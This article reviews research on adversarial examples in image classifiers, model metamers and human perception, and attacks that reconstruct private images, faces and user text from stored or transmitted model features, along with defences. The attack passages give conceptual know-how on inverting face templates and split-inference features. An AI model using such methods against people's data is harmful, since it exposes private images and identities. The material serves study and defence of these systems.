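Adversarial training, the usual defence against perturbation-based examples, makes a classifier give the same answer for all small changes to a training image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this can make invariance-based attacks easier. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label is unaffected by any perturbation, but an adversary can change the true class of any image it labels correctly without changing its output.

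They also show that testing for one kind of failure can miss the other. They used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions and a classifier that ignores 10 of the coordinates. In a perturbation-based attack, an adversary moves some of an outer point's length into the ignored coordinates, so the classifier labels it as inner even though it is still on the outer sphere. An invariance-based attack starts with a point on the inner sphere and increases its ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's output. Each attack works on points from only one of the spheres, so a test set made up mostly of inner points would make the classifier look safe from perturbations.

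In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turn the argument into a general trade-off. They consider only the classifier's predicted label and limit how far an image may change. Without a limit, an adversary who wanted to turn a 3 into an 8 could simply substitute any 8 that the classifier already misclassifies as a 3.

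The trade-off arises because simple measures of distance do not match human judgments of what an image shows. In the two-pixel task, the image (4,6) has its brighter pixel on the right. Adding 10 to both pixels gives (14,16), which has the same true class, but changing each pixel by only 1.1 can give (5.1,4.9), which has a different one. No single limit on the changes a classifier must ignore prevents errors on both images. A classifier that answers "right" for every change of up to 2 per pixel is wrong about (5.1,4.9). If training guarantees a constant answer only for changes of up to 0.5, the classifier avoids that error but may still wrongly change its answer for (14,16).

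A better distance measure would resolve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all the images of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had it could classify perfectly by choosing the nearest of one example per class.

Two changes to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch illustrate the mismatch between Euclidean distance and image content. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise. Both move the image by the same distance, but only the pineapple changes what it shows. Any picture with a small main object has this problem, because covering the object changes few pixels.

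### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, which they describe as the only vision task with classifiers that resist sizeable perturbations. Their algorithm tries to change a digit's true class while altering the image as little as possible. It searches training images of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. One version copies only the groups of pixels that seem necessary to change the digit, and altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in successful attempts. Another version blends the digit towards the match without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

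Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, automatic | 55% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
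| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is uncertain because Tramèr and colleagues also report 34 digits out of 100 that kept their label and 18 without agreement, for a total of 107. In the text of their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, so 48% is probably the result under the 70% rule. With either figure, the contrast between the manual and automatic attacks at 0.4 shows that an automatic attack can greatly underestimate how many digits are vulnerable.

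They then tested classifiers on the successfully altered digits and counted how often each classifier gave the new human label. One of the defences, Binary-ABS, reduces pictures to black and white. This removes most small changes in brightness, but it can also make two digits identical even though they look different to a person.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
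|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column, but the counts are small. Only 21 automatic attacks succeeded at the limit of 0.3, so 33% is seven digits. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended classifier scored 54% on digits with few changed pixels, slightly below two of the defended ones, and 0% at the limit of 0.3.

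Tramèr and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by training networks with the same architecture at perturbation limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with higher limits resisted perturbations better but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was also excessively invariant to changes of 0.3 or more, although adversarial training usually gives little protection beyond the limit used in training.

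Classifiers with mathematical guarantees also have this problem. Zhang and colleagues had published a classifier with a proof that it keeps the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST's test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automatically altered digits, including those that people had not relabelled, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it rests on the assumption that a change of this size leaves the true class the same.

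### Features that are too robust

A classifier that gives the wrong answer for so many possible images can still do well on the standard test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the data. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the training set contains few of the ambiguous digits that an overly robust classifier would get wrong. The classifier must also rely on features that predict the label in the test set and survive large perturbations, but that people do not use to identify the digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and is hard to change with perturbations of 0.4.

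They formalise the idea with an artificial task in which the true class, z, is −1 or 1. An input has one feature that defines the class and others that are merely correlated with it:

x₁ = z/2
x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, otherwise −z
x₃, x₄, … = z/√d plus random noise with variance k

There are d noisy features. The number k controls how closely the additional features relate to the class. In the wider world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples. Reducing k to just above 1 models this effect, and with k = 1.02, x₂ matches z about 99% of the time.

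A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is then about 99% accurate on the cleaned data. Since x₂ is always −1 or 1, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its sign, so the classifier looks extremely robust. But x₁ is always −0.5 or 0.5, so an adversary can reverse the true class by changing x₁ by 0.6, without changing the classifier's answer. Against changes of up to 0.99, the classifier's agreement with the true class can fall to zero.

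Tramèr and colleagues use the same task to explain the opposite failure. Each noisy feature predicts the label only weakly, but with k close to 1, a classifier that adds them all up is right about 84% of the time. A small change to every noisy feature can reverse its answer, and the change needed per feature shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as features are added. Tramèr and colleagues state that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data relies on these features, because a few of the labels are wrong. But the errors are random, so the noisy features add no information about the label once x₁ is known. The sign of x₁ alone gives the best accuracy, and no change smaller than 0.5 affects it. The explanation therefore works only if x₁ is hard for the classifier to learn, an alternative they also mention.

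The construction proves that a classifier can do well on a cleaned dataset while being excessively invariant, but it doesn't show that digit classifiers work this way. The certified classifier is better evidence about real digits, because it could be so robust on new test images only if they contained some predictive feature that survives large perturbations.

Researchers who know which features should not matter can randomise them in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended classifier.

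### Training against both attacks

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the trade-off with another MNIST classifier and tried to reduce it. They tested the classifier on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand, and counted answers as correct if they matched the human labels. Adversarial training against perturbations of up to 0.3 raised accuracy on perturbed digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered accuracy on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

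Adding invariance-based examples to the training data requires correct labels for them. Rauter and colleagues found that the attack algorithm's labels were often wrong, as expected from its modest success rates with people. Training the undefended network further on 500 examples with these labels reduced its accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. They therefore asked ten people to label the examples and used the most common answer. Training on the relabeled examples after ordinary adversarial training still reduced protection against perturbations from 88.9% to 52.1%.

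Training on both kinds at the same time worked better. The network scored 79.0% on perturbed digits, 71.0% on hand-altered ones and 96.0% on ordinary ones. For someone who expects a mixture of attacks, this is a better compromise than either method alone, but the undefended network still did better on hand-altered digits, at 80.0%. The results also fluctuated during training, and at one earlier point the scores on the two kinds of attack were 87% and 76%. Rauter and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and larger networks.

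These experiments test a classifier's final prediction, but its features can behave differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which adversarial training made it harder, not easier, to find images of different classes with nearly the same logits.

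## Adversarial training and human recognition of matched images

An image can have nearly the same features as a photograph without looking anything like it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training makes such images harder to find. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained to withstand small perturbations.

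Standard training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that a small perturbation can cause:

average of max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, x is an image, y is its class and δ is the perturbation. In practice, a few gradient steps on each training image approximate the worst perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.8% of its range.

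Adversarial training made the networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the robust network classified 57.9% of unaltered images and 35.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76.1% and 0.1% for the standard network. Most of the experiments used an easier version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects. On this version, the robust network scored 92.4% on unaltered images and 81.9% under attack, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for the standard network.

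### Matching the features of another photograph

The features in this experiment are the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. The search uses Mahendran and Vedaldi's method without the natural-image prior. It starts from one photograph, the source, and changes its pixels until its features are close to those of another photograph, the target.

The result often still looked like the source when the search used the standard network, whereas the robust network gave an inexact but recognisable likeness of the target from several different sources. The two networks differed in the same way when the search started from random noise. The robust network's features could also be inverted into recognisable images of objects from classes absent from its training data.

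Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change to the source could closely match the target's features in the standard network, but in the robust network the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends well beyond the small changes it directly protects against.

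They also searched for images whose features mixed those of two photographs. The robust network gave plausible intermediate pictures, without the ghostly overlays that come from averaging pixels. i-RevNet's exact inverse had produced noisy pictures in a similar test.

Engstrom and colleagues call robust features "approximately invertible". But there are only 2,048 features, so many different images must still have nearly the same feature values. The experiment shows only that the search tends to find one that resembles the target. Their evidence for the resemblance is a set of example pictures, and they did not test what people see in them.

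### Why reduced sensitivity has this effect

Suppose images differ only in overall brightness, s, which ranges from 0 to 10 in photographs, and the strength of a faint pattern, t, which ranges from 0 to 0.1. Both help predict the class, and a standard network computes the code s + 100t.

The source has s = 2 and the target has s = 8. Both have t = 0, so their codes are 2 and 8. The code is 100 times as sensitive to t as to s, so gradient descent starting from the source changes t 100 times as much and ends at about s = 2.0006 and t = 0.06. The code is now 8, but the image is still as dark as the source.

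Adversarial training discourages this dependence on t, because a perturbation of 0.1 could change the code by 10. If the robust network's code is s, the search can match the target's code only by raising the brightness from 2 to 8, and the result looks like the target. This change of 6 is much larger than the perturbations of 0.1 used in training.

In this example, an attacker who changes t alters a real clue to the class that people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues cite work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that real adversarial perturbations may also alter predictive features. The matching experiment is consistent with this view, since it shows that faint patterns can give an image the features a standard network computes for a different object. It does not show that these patterns predict anything in photographs, because a network could also be sensitive to patterns that predict nothing.

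The example also helps explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a smoothness penalty, which suppresses many faint patterns during the search. Adversarial training builds a similar restriction into the network. As Engstrom and colleagues stress, their search has no prior, so the pictures depend on the model alone. But they also describe adversarial training as a prior on the features, so the natural appearance still comes partly from an assumption people chose.

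### Decoders for robust encoders

If robust features depend less on faint patterns, they should also be easier for a trained decoder to turn back into images. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained decoders for standard and robust versions of three classifiers. Each decoder mirrors its encoder's architecture. The table shows results for decoders trained with a pixel loss and a feature loss.

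| Encoder and dataset | PSNR, standard / robust | Classification accuracy, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 14.5 / 17.2 dB | 53.7% / 39.8% |
| VGG-16, part of ImageNet | 18.4 / 21.1 dB | 65.0% / 48.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 / 22.1 dB | 93.8% / 89.4% |

The largest improvement is on CIFAR-10, where the typical pixel error falls from 13.5% to 7.8% of the pixel range. All three robust encoders classify unaltered images less accurately than the standard ones, so better reconstructions do not imply a better classifier.

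More robustness did not always improve reconstruction. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet with four perturbation limits. PSNR rose from 13.1 dB without adversarial training to 15.5 dB at a limit of 2, but only to 15.6 dB at a limit of 4. Two other measures, which compare structure and deep features, were best at a limit of 2. Classification accuracy fell with every increase in the limit.

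They also applied Engstrom and colleagues' search to the robust AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It reached 16.7 dB, compared with 17.2 dB for their own decoder and 15.3 dB for Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for a standard network. However, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder scored best on the measures of structure and deep features.

These results could mean that robust features contain more information, or only that a simple decoder can invert them more easily. One experiment supports the second explanation. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged images tenfold in each dimension before encoding them, so the encoder's output had roughly a hundred times as many numbers for the same picture. PSNR rose from 17.2 to 24.0 dB with the robust encoder but fell from 15.1 to 13.1 dB with the standard one. Having too few numbers in the output can hardly explain the standard encoder's poor result on enlarged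 images.

### Testing whether people recognise metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people what they saw in matched images, or metamers. If a network ignores only differences that don't matter for human recognition, people should recognise a metamer as the same kind of object as the original. If they cannot, the network treats the two images as equivalent even though people would put them in different categories.

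In traditional experiments on human metamers, people judge whether two images look identical. Feather and colleagues considered this criterion too strict for a network trained only to recognise objects, since people can notice differences unrelated to the category. Their test therefore requires only that people choose the right category.

They made metamers from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and aeroplanes. Each search started from white noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to match all the outputs of one layer. They left out any natural-image prior because it could hide the model's invariances. When the layer ended in a rectifier, they also changed how the search computed the rectifier's gradient, which is normally zero for negative inputs, because the initial noise produced many of them.

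Gradient descent never matches the features exactly, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for success. First, the metamer's features had to be closer to the original's than chance would explain, using a million random pairs of training images as the baseline. They measured closeness with two kinds of correlation and the ratio of signal to error. Second, the model had to assign the metamer to the same category as the original, out of 16. Very few images met the first condition but not the second.

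Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. With unaltered photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version of the task were right 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well.

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision models in two experiments. In one, 22 people judged metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet. In the other, 21 people judged metamers from five models trained on larger datasets. These five models came from work on CLIP, semi-weakly supervised learning and vision transformers.

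Metamers from early layers looked much like the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth in all ten models and was near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The models classified their own metamers as accurately as the original photographs. People's mistakes at the late layers showed no reliable pattern, so people seem to have been guessing. Poor matches do not explain the low recognition, because the features of the metamers and the originals often had correlations close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict recognition.

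Two speech recognition networks gave a similar result. People had to identify which of 793 words they heard, and their accuracy fell sharply for sounds matched at late layers.

### Training without labels and training against attacks

Training on category labels might have caused the mismatch, since people learn to see mostly without them. So Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised models, including SimCLR. At intermediate layers, some had more recognisable metamers than comparable supervised networks, but recognition again approached chance by the final layers.

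This is compatible with the natural-looking samples that Bordes and colleagues drew from SimCLR's features, because their diffusion model favours natural images, while Feather and colleagues' search accepts any image that matches the representation. Natural-looking samples therefore cannot show that a model shares human invariances.

Ordinary classifiers also rely more on texture than people do. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on stylised pictures, which make texture less useful as a clue and shape more useful. Metamers from these networks were no easier for people to recognise than those from the standard networks.

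People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models more often than metamers from the corresponding standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit, probably because a random perturbation of an image with 150,528 values typically has only about 1/388 of its length in any one direction. Such a perturbation would therefore rarely affect the few directions to which a network is most sensitive, and training on it would do little to reduce that sensitivity.

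Late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues also note that asking people to choose among 16 categories makes recognition look better than it is, because people can score above chance even on severely distorted pictures.

Robust features are therefore closer to human perception than standard ones, but they can still fail to capture differences that people use, as happened in Tramèr and colleagues' robust digit classifiers. Adversarial training makes it harder for noise to affect a network in the same way as a large change to the image, but it can make the network ignore small changes that matter.

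### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also gave each model's metamers to the other models. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of the vision models, the other models' average accuracy on a layer's metamers strongly predicted human accuracy on them.

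Feather and colleagues conclude that many invariances are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of them. If all the networks had shared the same non-human invariances, they would have recognised each other's metamers even though people could not.

The brightness example suggests how this could happen. A standard network's metamer can keep the wrong brightness because a faint pattern makes up the difference in the code. Another network that responds to a different pattern would encode the metamer and the original image differently. The first network's apparent invariance to brightness then depends on its excessive sensitivity to the pattern, so the metamer shows both kinds of failure. This would explain why adversarial training, which directly reduces only sensitivity, also makes metamers more recognisable.

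People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, but researchers can't test this in the same way, because making a metamer requires detailed access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues respond that several changes to the models substantially reduced such invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them to this degree.

They also suggest that the brain may not discard information the way these networks do. It could keep an object's identity and pose in separate directions of its code, and so recognise the object from any angle without losing information about the angle. i-RevNet, which keeps such details until its final stage, would in principle pass the metamer test at every earlier layer, because no other image has the same features. Passing is therefore weak evidence of human-like vision. Feather and colleagues note that even a model that copies its input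 would pass.

### Robustness does not predict recognisability

A robust classifier gives the same answer for every image that people cannot distinguish from the original. The metamer test measures the reverse, whether people give the same answer for every image that the model cannot distinguish from the original at the chosen layer. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of last-layer metamers was 0.73. This correlation mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

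Two variants of AlexNet provide clearer evidence. LowpassAlexNet blurs its features slightly before reducing their resolution, so that fine detail does not turn into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet starts with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their outputs during training. Both were more resistant to perturbations than the standard AlexNet, by about the same amount. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate layers, with little improvement at the last layers.

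Other common measures did not predict recognisability either. Models that performed better on unusual images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, did not have more recognisable metamers. Recognisability was also not significantly correlated with how well a model predicts activity in four visual areas of the macaque brain, after correction for multiple tests. Some of the networks that failed the metamer test had been among the best at predicting this activity.

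### Does starting from noise bias the test?

A search that starts from white noise isn't pushed to remove noise that doesn't affect the features, so it will tend to find unnatural images even if natural ones have the same code. One could object that the test mainly measures how much of the initial noise remains.

Feather and colleagues found that other optimisation procedures changed the metamers' appearance somewhat, but recognition remained poor. They also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search for a standard AlexNet, with two different step sizes. This made the metamers more recognisable, but they were still less recognisable than those from an adversarially trained network without penalties, and they still looked very different from photographs. The penalties also worsened the match. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first rectifier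 layer met the conditions for success, so the researchers used weaker penalties at early layers.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not sample a model's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling cannot explain the mismatch between models and people, because even one unrecognisable metamer shows that the model treats two images as equivalent when people do not. But it could affect comparisons between models if the search finds unnatural images more easily for some models than for others.

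Another answer to the objection is that when Engstrom and colleagues started their searches from photographs, the result with a standard network often still looked like the source photograph. Starting from a natural image is therefore little improvement, because it can replace an unrecognisable metamer with a recognisable picture of the wrong object.

In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the starting image with human observers. Their models, which are much simpler than deep networks, average brightness or contrast energy over windows that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. The experiments measured how large these windows can be before people notice a difference between images that the model represents identically.

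When people compared two synthesised images, starting the searches from photographs instead of white noise reduced this maximum size. Starting from noise had therefore made the model's invariances look closer to human ones than they were, probably because different samples of white noise look alike to people. When people compared a synthesised image with the original photograph, the starting image did not have this effect. These results show that starting from noise can hide a mismatch between a model and human perception as well as exaggerate one, though they may not carry over to deep networks.

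### Ensembles, transformers and human metamers

If many of a network's invariances are specific to that network, matching an image's representations in several networks at once should give more recognisable images. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching networks every ten steps during the search. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and evaluated the results with other classifiers and nine image measures, without human judges.

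At the late layers, metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, but those matched to four standard convolutional networks at once, including AlexNet and the newer ConvNeXt, looked natural and were recognisable. This supports the idea that many invariances are specific to individual networks. However, matching four networks also fixes many more activation values than matching one, so some of the improvement may come from having more information about the original image.

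An ensemble of four standard vision transformers (DeiT, ViT, Swin and XCiT) produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, so combining networks does not always help. An ensemble of adversarially trained versions of the same transformers produced natural-looking images, but the paper is inconsistent about how recognisable they were. Its introduction describes their recognisability as low, while its results section counts robust ensembles among those with consistently recognisable metamers. None of the four transformers is a recent encoder such as DINOv3 or SigLIP2.

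*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* takes a different approach to transformer features. It uses a diffusion model to combine a blurred view of a whole scene with sharp detail from the places where a person looked, to try to create scenes that match what the person understood. As with Bordes and colleagues' samples, natural-looking results are not evidence that the encoder's invariances match human ones.

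All these methods start from a model's invariances and then test whether people share them. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) search for human metamers more directly. They change a photograph step by step and use people's answers to find when the change becomes noticeable. A network determines only the directions of change. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because earlier work had found that it approximated human metamers best.

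The directions come from Gram matrices, which describe how strongly pairs of filters respond together:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. Summing over all positions discards location and keeps an overall description of texture. Kamao and colleagues computed these matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, an intermediate and a late layer. They reduced each layer's matrices to three main components and altered a photograph along one component at a time. In each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered picture for 200 milliseconds each, then a third picture, and said which of the first two it matched. The program used the answers to adjust the next alteration.

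People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer statistics than in late-layer ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less aligned with human vision than its later processing. This comparison depends on the scale used to measure the changes, which they set by how much each component varies among photographs.

Feather and colleagues instead found the largest mismatch in late layers, but they looked for the opposite kind of mismatch. They looked for differences that people notice but that leave a network's features unchanged, which are rare in early layers because these discard little information. Kamao and colleagues find changes that alter a network's features but that people miss, and a layer that keeps more detail than people can see will produce many of them. The tasks also differ, since people can notice changes in a picture that are much too small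 to stop them recognizing what it shows.

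## Recovering private images from stored or transmitted features

The attacks described so far change an image to mislead a model. An adversary who obtains an image's features can also do harm by reconstructing what the image showed.

Many systems store or send features in place of pictures. A face recognition system keeps a template, the code its model computes from a person's photograph, and compares new photographs with it. *DiffMI* (2025) notes that operators often store these codes unencrypted and consider them "non-sensitive". In split inference, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features, instead of the photograph, to a server that runs the rest.

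### What the attacker needs

Every attack requires the features, which might come from a leaked database, an intercepted transmission or the server that legitimately receives them. How much the attacker can then recover depends largely on access to the encoder. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) distinguishes three cases of such access.

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can compute the code of any candidate image and how that code changes with each pixel. The attacker can then use gradient descent to adjust the image so that its code moves closer to the stored or transmitted one, with a learned prior to keep the result natural. Many systems use public encoders such as CLIP unchanged, so the weights are often public.

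An attacker who can only query the encoder can submit images, collect their codes and train a decoder on the pairs. This can take few images. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) attacked a late layer of a ResNet-50 this way, starting from a pretrained image generator. With 4,096 pairs, a classifier choosing among 1,000 classes assigned 36.8% of the reconstructions to the original image's class. With 128 pairs, the figure was still 27.7%.

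An attacker who has neither the encoder's weights nor the ability to query it must build a substitute encoder from a collection of codes. For example, if a two-pixel image has the code 16, an attacker who doesn't know whether the encoder adds or multiplies the pixels cannot tell whether the image was (8,8) or (2,8). *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to reduce this problem for faces by training one decoder on several template extractors, so that it can also invert templates from extractors not used in training.

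The attacker also needs images similar to the private ones, or a generator already trained on such images. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes the attacker collects public faces from the internet or generates synthetic ones. The closer these faces are to the target, the more often the prior will fill in missing details correctly.

### Features inside vision-language models

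A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder that turns the picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's text. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 about two thirds of the way through the language model. The device runs the first part and sends the resulting features to the server, which is the attacker and knows the first part's weights. A trained decoder makes a first reconstruction, and gradient descent adjusts it so that its features better match the ones received.

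They tested the attack on 1,000 images from each of three collections, using training images from the same collections. For Qwen3-VL, the PSNR was 19.2 dB for faces, 17.4 dB for everyday scenes and 17.1 dB for flowers, which correspond to typical pixel errors of 11% to 14% of the range of pixel values. The best earlier method scored between 13.7 and 15.6 dB. Two other methods scored below 8 dB, but they are weak comparisons because even a plain mid-grey picture scores at least 6 dB.

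The gradient descent step could change pixel values by an average of at most about 1% of their range, so nearly all of the reconstruction's accuracy comes from the decoder and its prior. Jin and colleagues measured pixel error and structural similarity, neither of which measures whether the reconstructed faces are recognisable as the same people.

The user's text was much easier to recover. For both models, the attack reproduced 119 of 120 questions about everyday scenes exactly. Text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker who knows the weights can test candidates one by one.

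An attacker can also recover personal details from features without reconstructing the image. Jin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict ten attributes, such as glasses or hair colour, from the features. Average balanced accuracy was between 77% and 83% at every depth tested, compared with 50% for guessing. *CapRecover* (2025) likewise tries to recover a caption or label directly from the features.

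In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could read five-character access codes from the features of document pages. The codes were random and had not occurred in training, so a decoder could not produce them from its prior, as it can a convincing face. The attacker did not have the encoder's weights, only pairs of pages and their features. In the larger of two tests, the attacker trained on 192 pages and tried to read the codes on 48 others.

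Zhou and colleagues compared models that have a vision encoder with models that pass image patches almost directly to the language model. Their attack exactly recovered 42 of 48 codes from Gemma4 and 46 from Fuyu, neither of which has an encoder. It recovered none from Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, which have encoders, although it almost always found where the code was. The researchers conclude that a vision encoder acts as a privacy boundary.

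That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Zero successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and 192 pages may be too few to train a decoder. Jin and colleagues, who had tens of thousands of training images for most of their tests, recovered recognisable pictures from features much deeper in LLaVA-1.5. The language model computes those features from the same kind of tokens that Zhou and colleagues attacked, so the tokens must contain more about the image than the smaller decoder could extract. Pictures with a 13% pixel error could easily blur a small code, so it is still unknown whether the tokens contain enough to read one.

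### The actual picture or a plausible one

Ren and colleagues' attack shows that reconstructions can become much more recognisable with almost no gain in pixel accuracy. Its first stage converts features into the internal code of an image generator. Its second stage, adapted from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, makes the result look more natural. On features from the last block of DINOv2, the first stage alone gave a pixel accuracy (PSNR) of 19.9 dB, and a classifier recognised the original's class in 9.2% of the reconstructions. Adding the second stage raised the recognition rate to 42.8% but the PSNR only to 20.1 dB.

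The second stage receives only the output of the first, so it cannot add information about the private image. The class must already have been recoverable from the blurred version, and the generator made it visible. Some of the detail the generator added may be invented, as with adversarially trained decoders.

Ren and colleagues also used a vision-language model to describe the original and the reconstruction, and then to judge whether both descriptions named the same main object. When they ran the second stage for ten steps instead of one on the late ResNet-50 layer, agreement rose from 18.0% to 38.3% while PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.2 dB, so the attacker learned more about what the picture showed from a less accurate copy. The agreement measure is rough, because reconstructions from an early layer with a typical pixel error of 3% scored only 70.1%.

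Reconstructions from CLIP features are often less exact. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model guided by CLIP features to reconstruct photographs of scenes. The results preserved layout, poses and cues to people's age and skin tone, but their PSNR was only 13.6 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 21% of the full pixel range. A flat image in the photograph's average colour can score nearly as well. The privacy risk here comes from what the reconstruction reveals about its subject, which PSNR hardly measures.

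### Face templates

A reconstructed face can succeed by fooling the recognition system or by looking like the person. *LBFTI* (2026) aims for both. The reconstruction's template has to be similar enough to the stolen one to pass verification, and the reconstructed eyes, nose and mouth should look right to a human.

Passing verification on the system that produced the template is weak evidence that a reconstruction resembles the true face. Sabour and colleagues' work on feature adversaries showed that an image can match another's code without resembling it. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore uses a separate face recognition model to compare the reconstruction with the true face, and sets the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. A pattern that exploits one model's peculiarities is less likely to pass this test, although the comparison is still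 made by a network rather than a person.

Verification rates directly measure the security risk. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on unprotected templates had success rates over 90%. It also cites results in which attackers could still re-identify at least 30% of users when a defended model's accuracy was 80% or more.

Even a reconstruction with a perfect likeness differs from the original photograph, because a good template changes little with pose, lighting or background, and the decoder has to fill in much of that detail. These differences give the person little protection if the face is right.

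### Defences and their costs

A defence must make features less revealing while keeping them useful. It must also work against an attacker who knows about it and retrains on the protected features, since a decoder trained on ordinary features may fail only because the protected ones differ from its training data. The table compares several defences tested by Zhou and colleagues and Athanasiou and colleagues. DreamSim is a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity, so a higher value means a less faithful reconstruction.

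| Study | Defence | Attack result, without / with defence | Task accuracy, without / with defence | Attacker retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Weak noise | 21 / 18 of 24 codes read | not reported | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rounding to 3 bits | 21 / 19 of 24 codes read | not reported | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pooling neighbouring tokens | 21 / 0 of 24 codes read | not reported | yes |
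| Athanasiou and colleagues | Strong noise | DreamSim 0.34 / 0.68 | 83.9% / 17.4% (scenes) | no |
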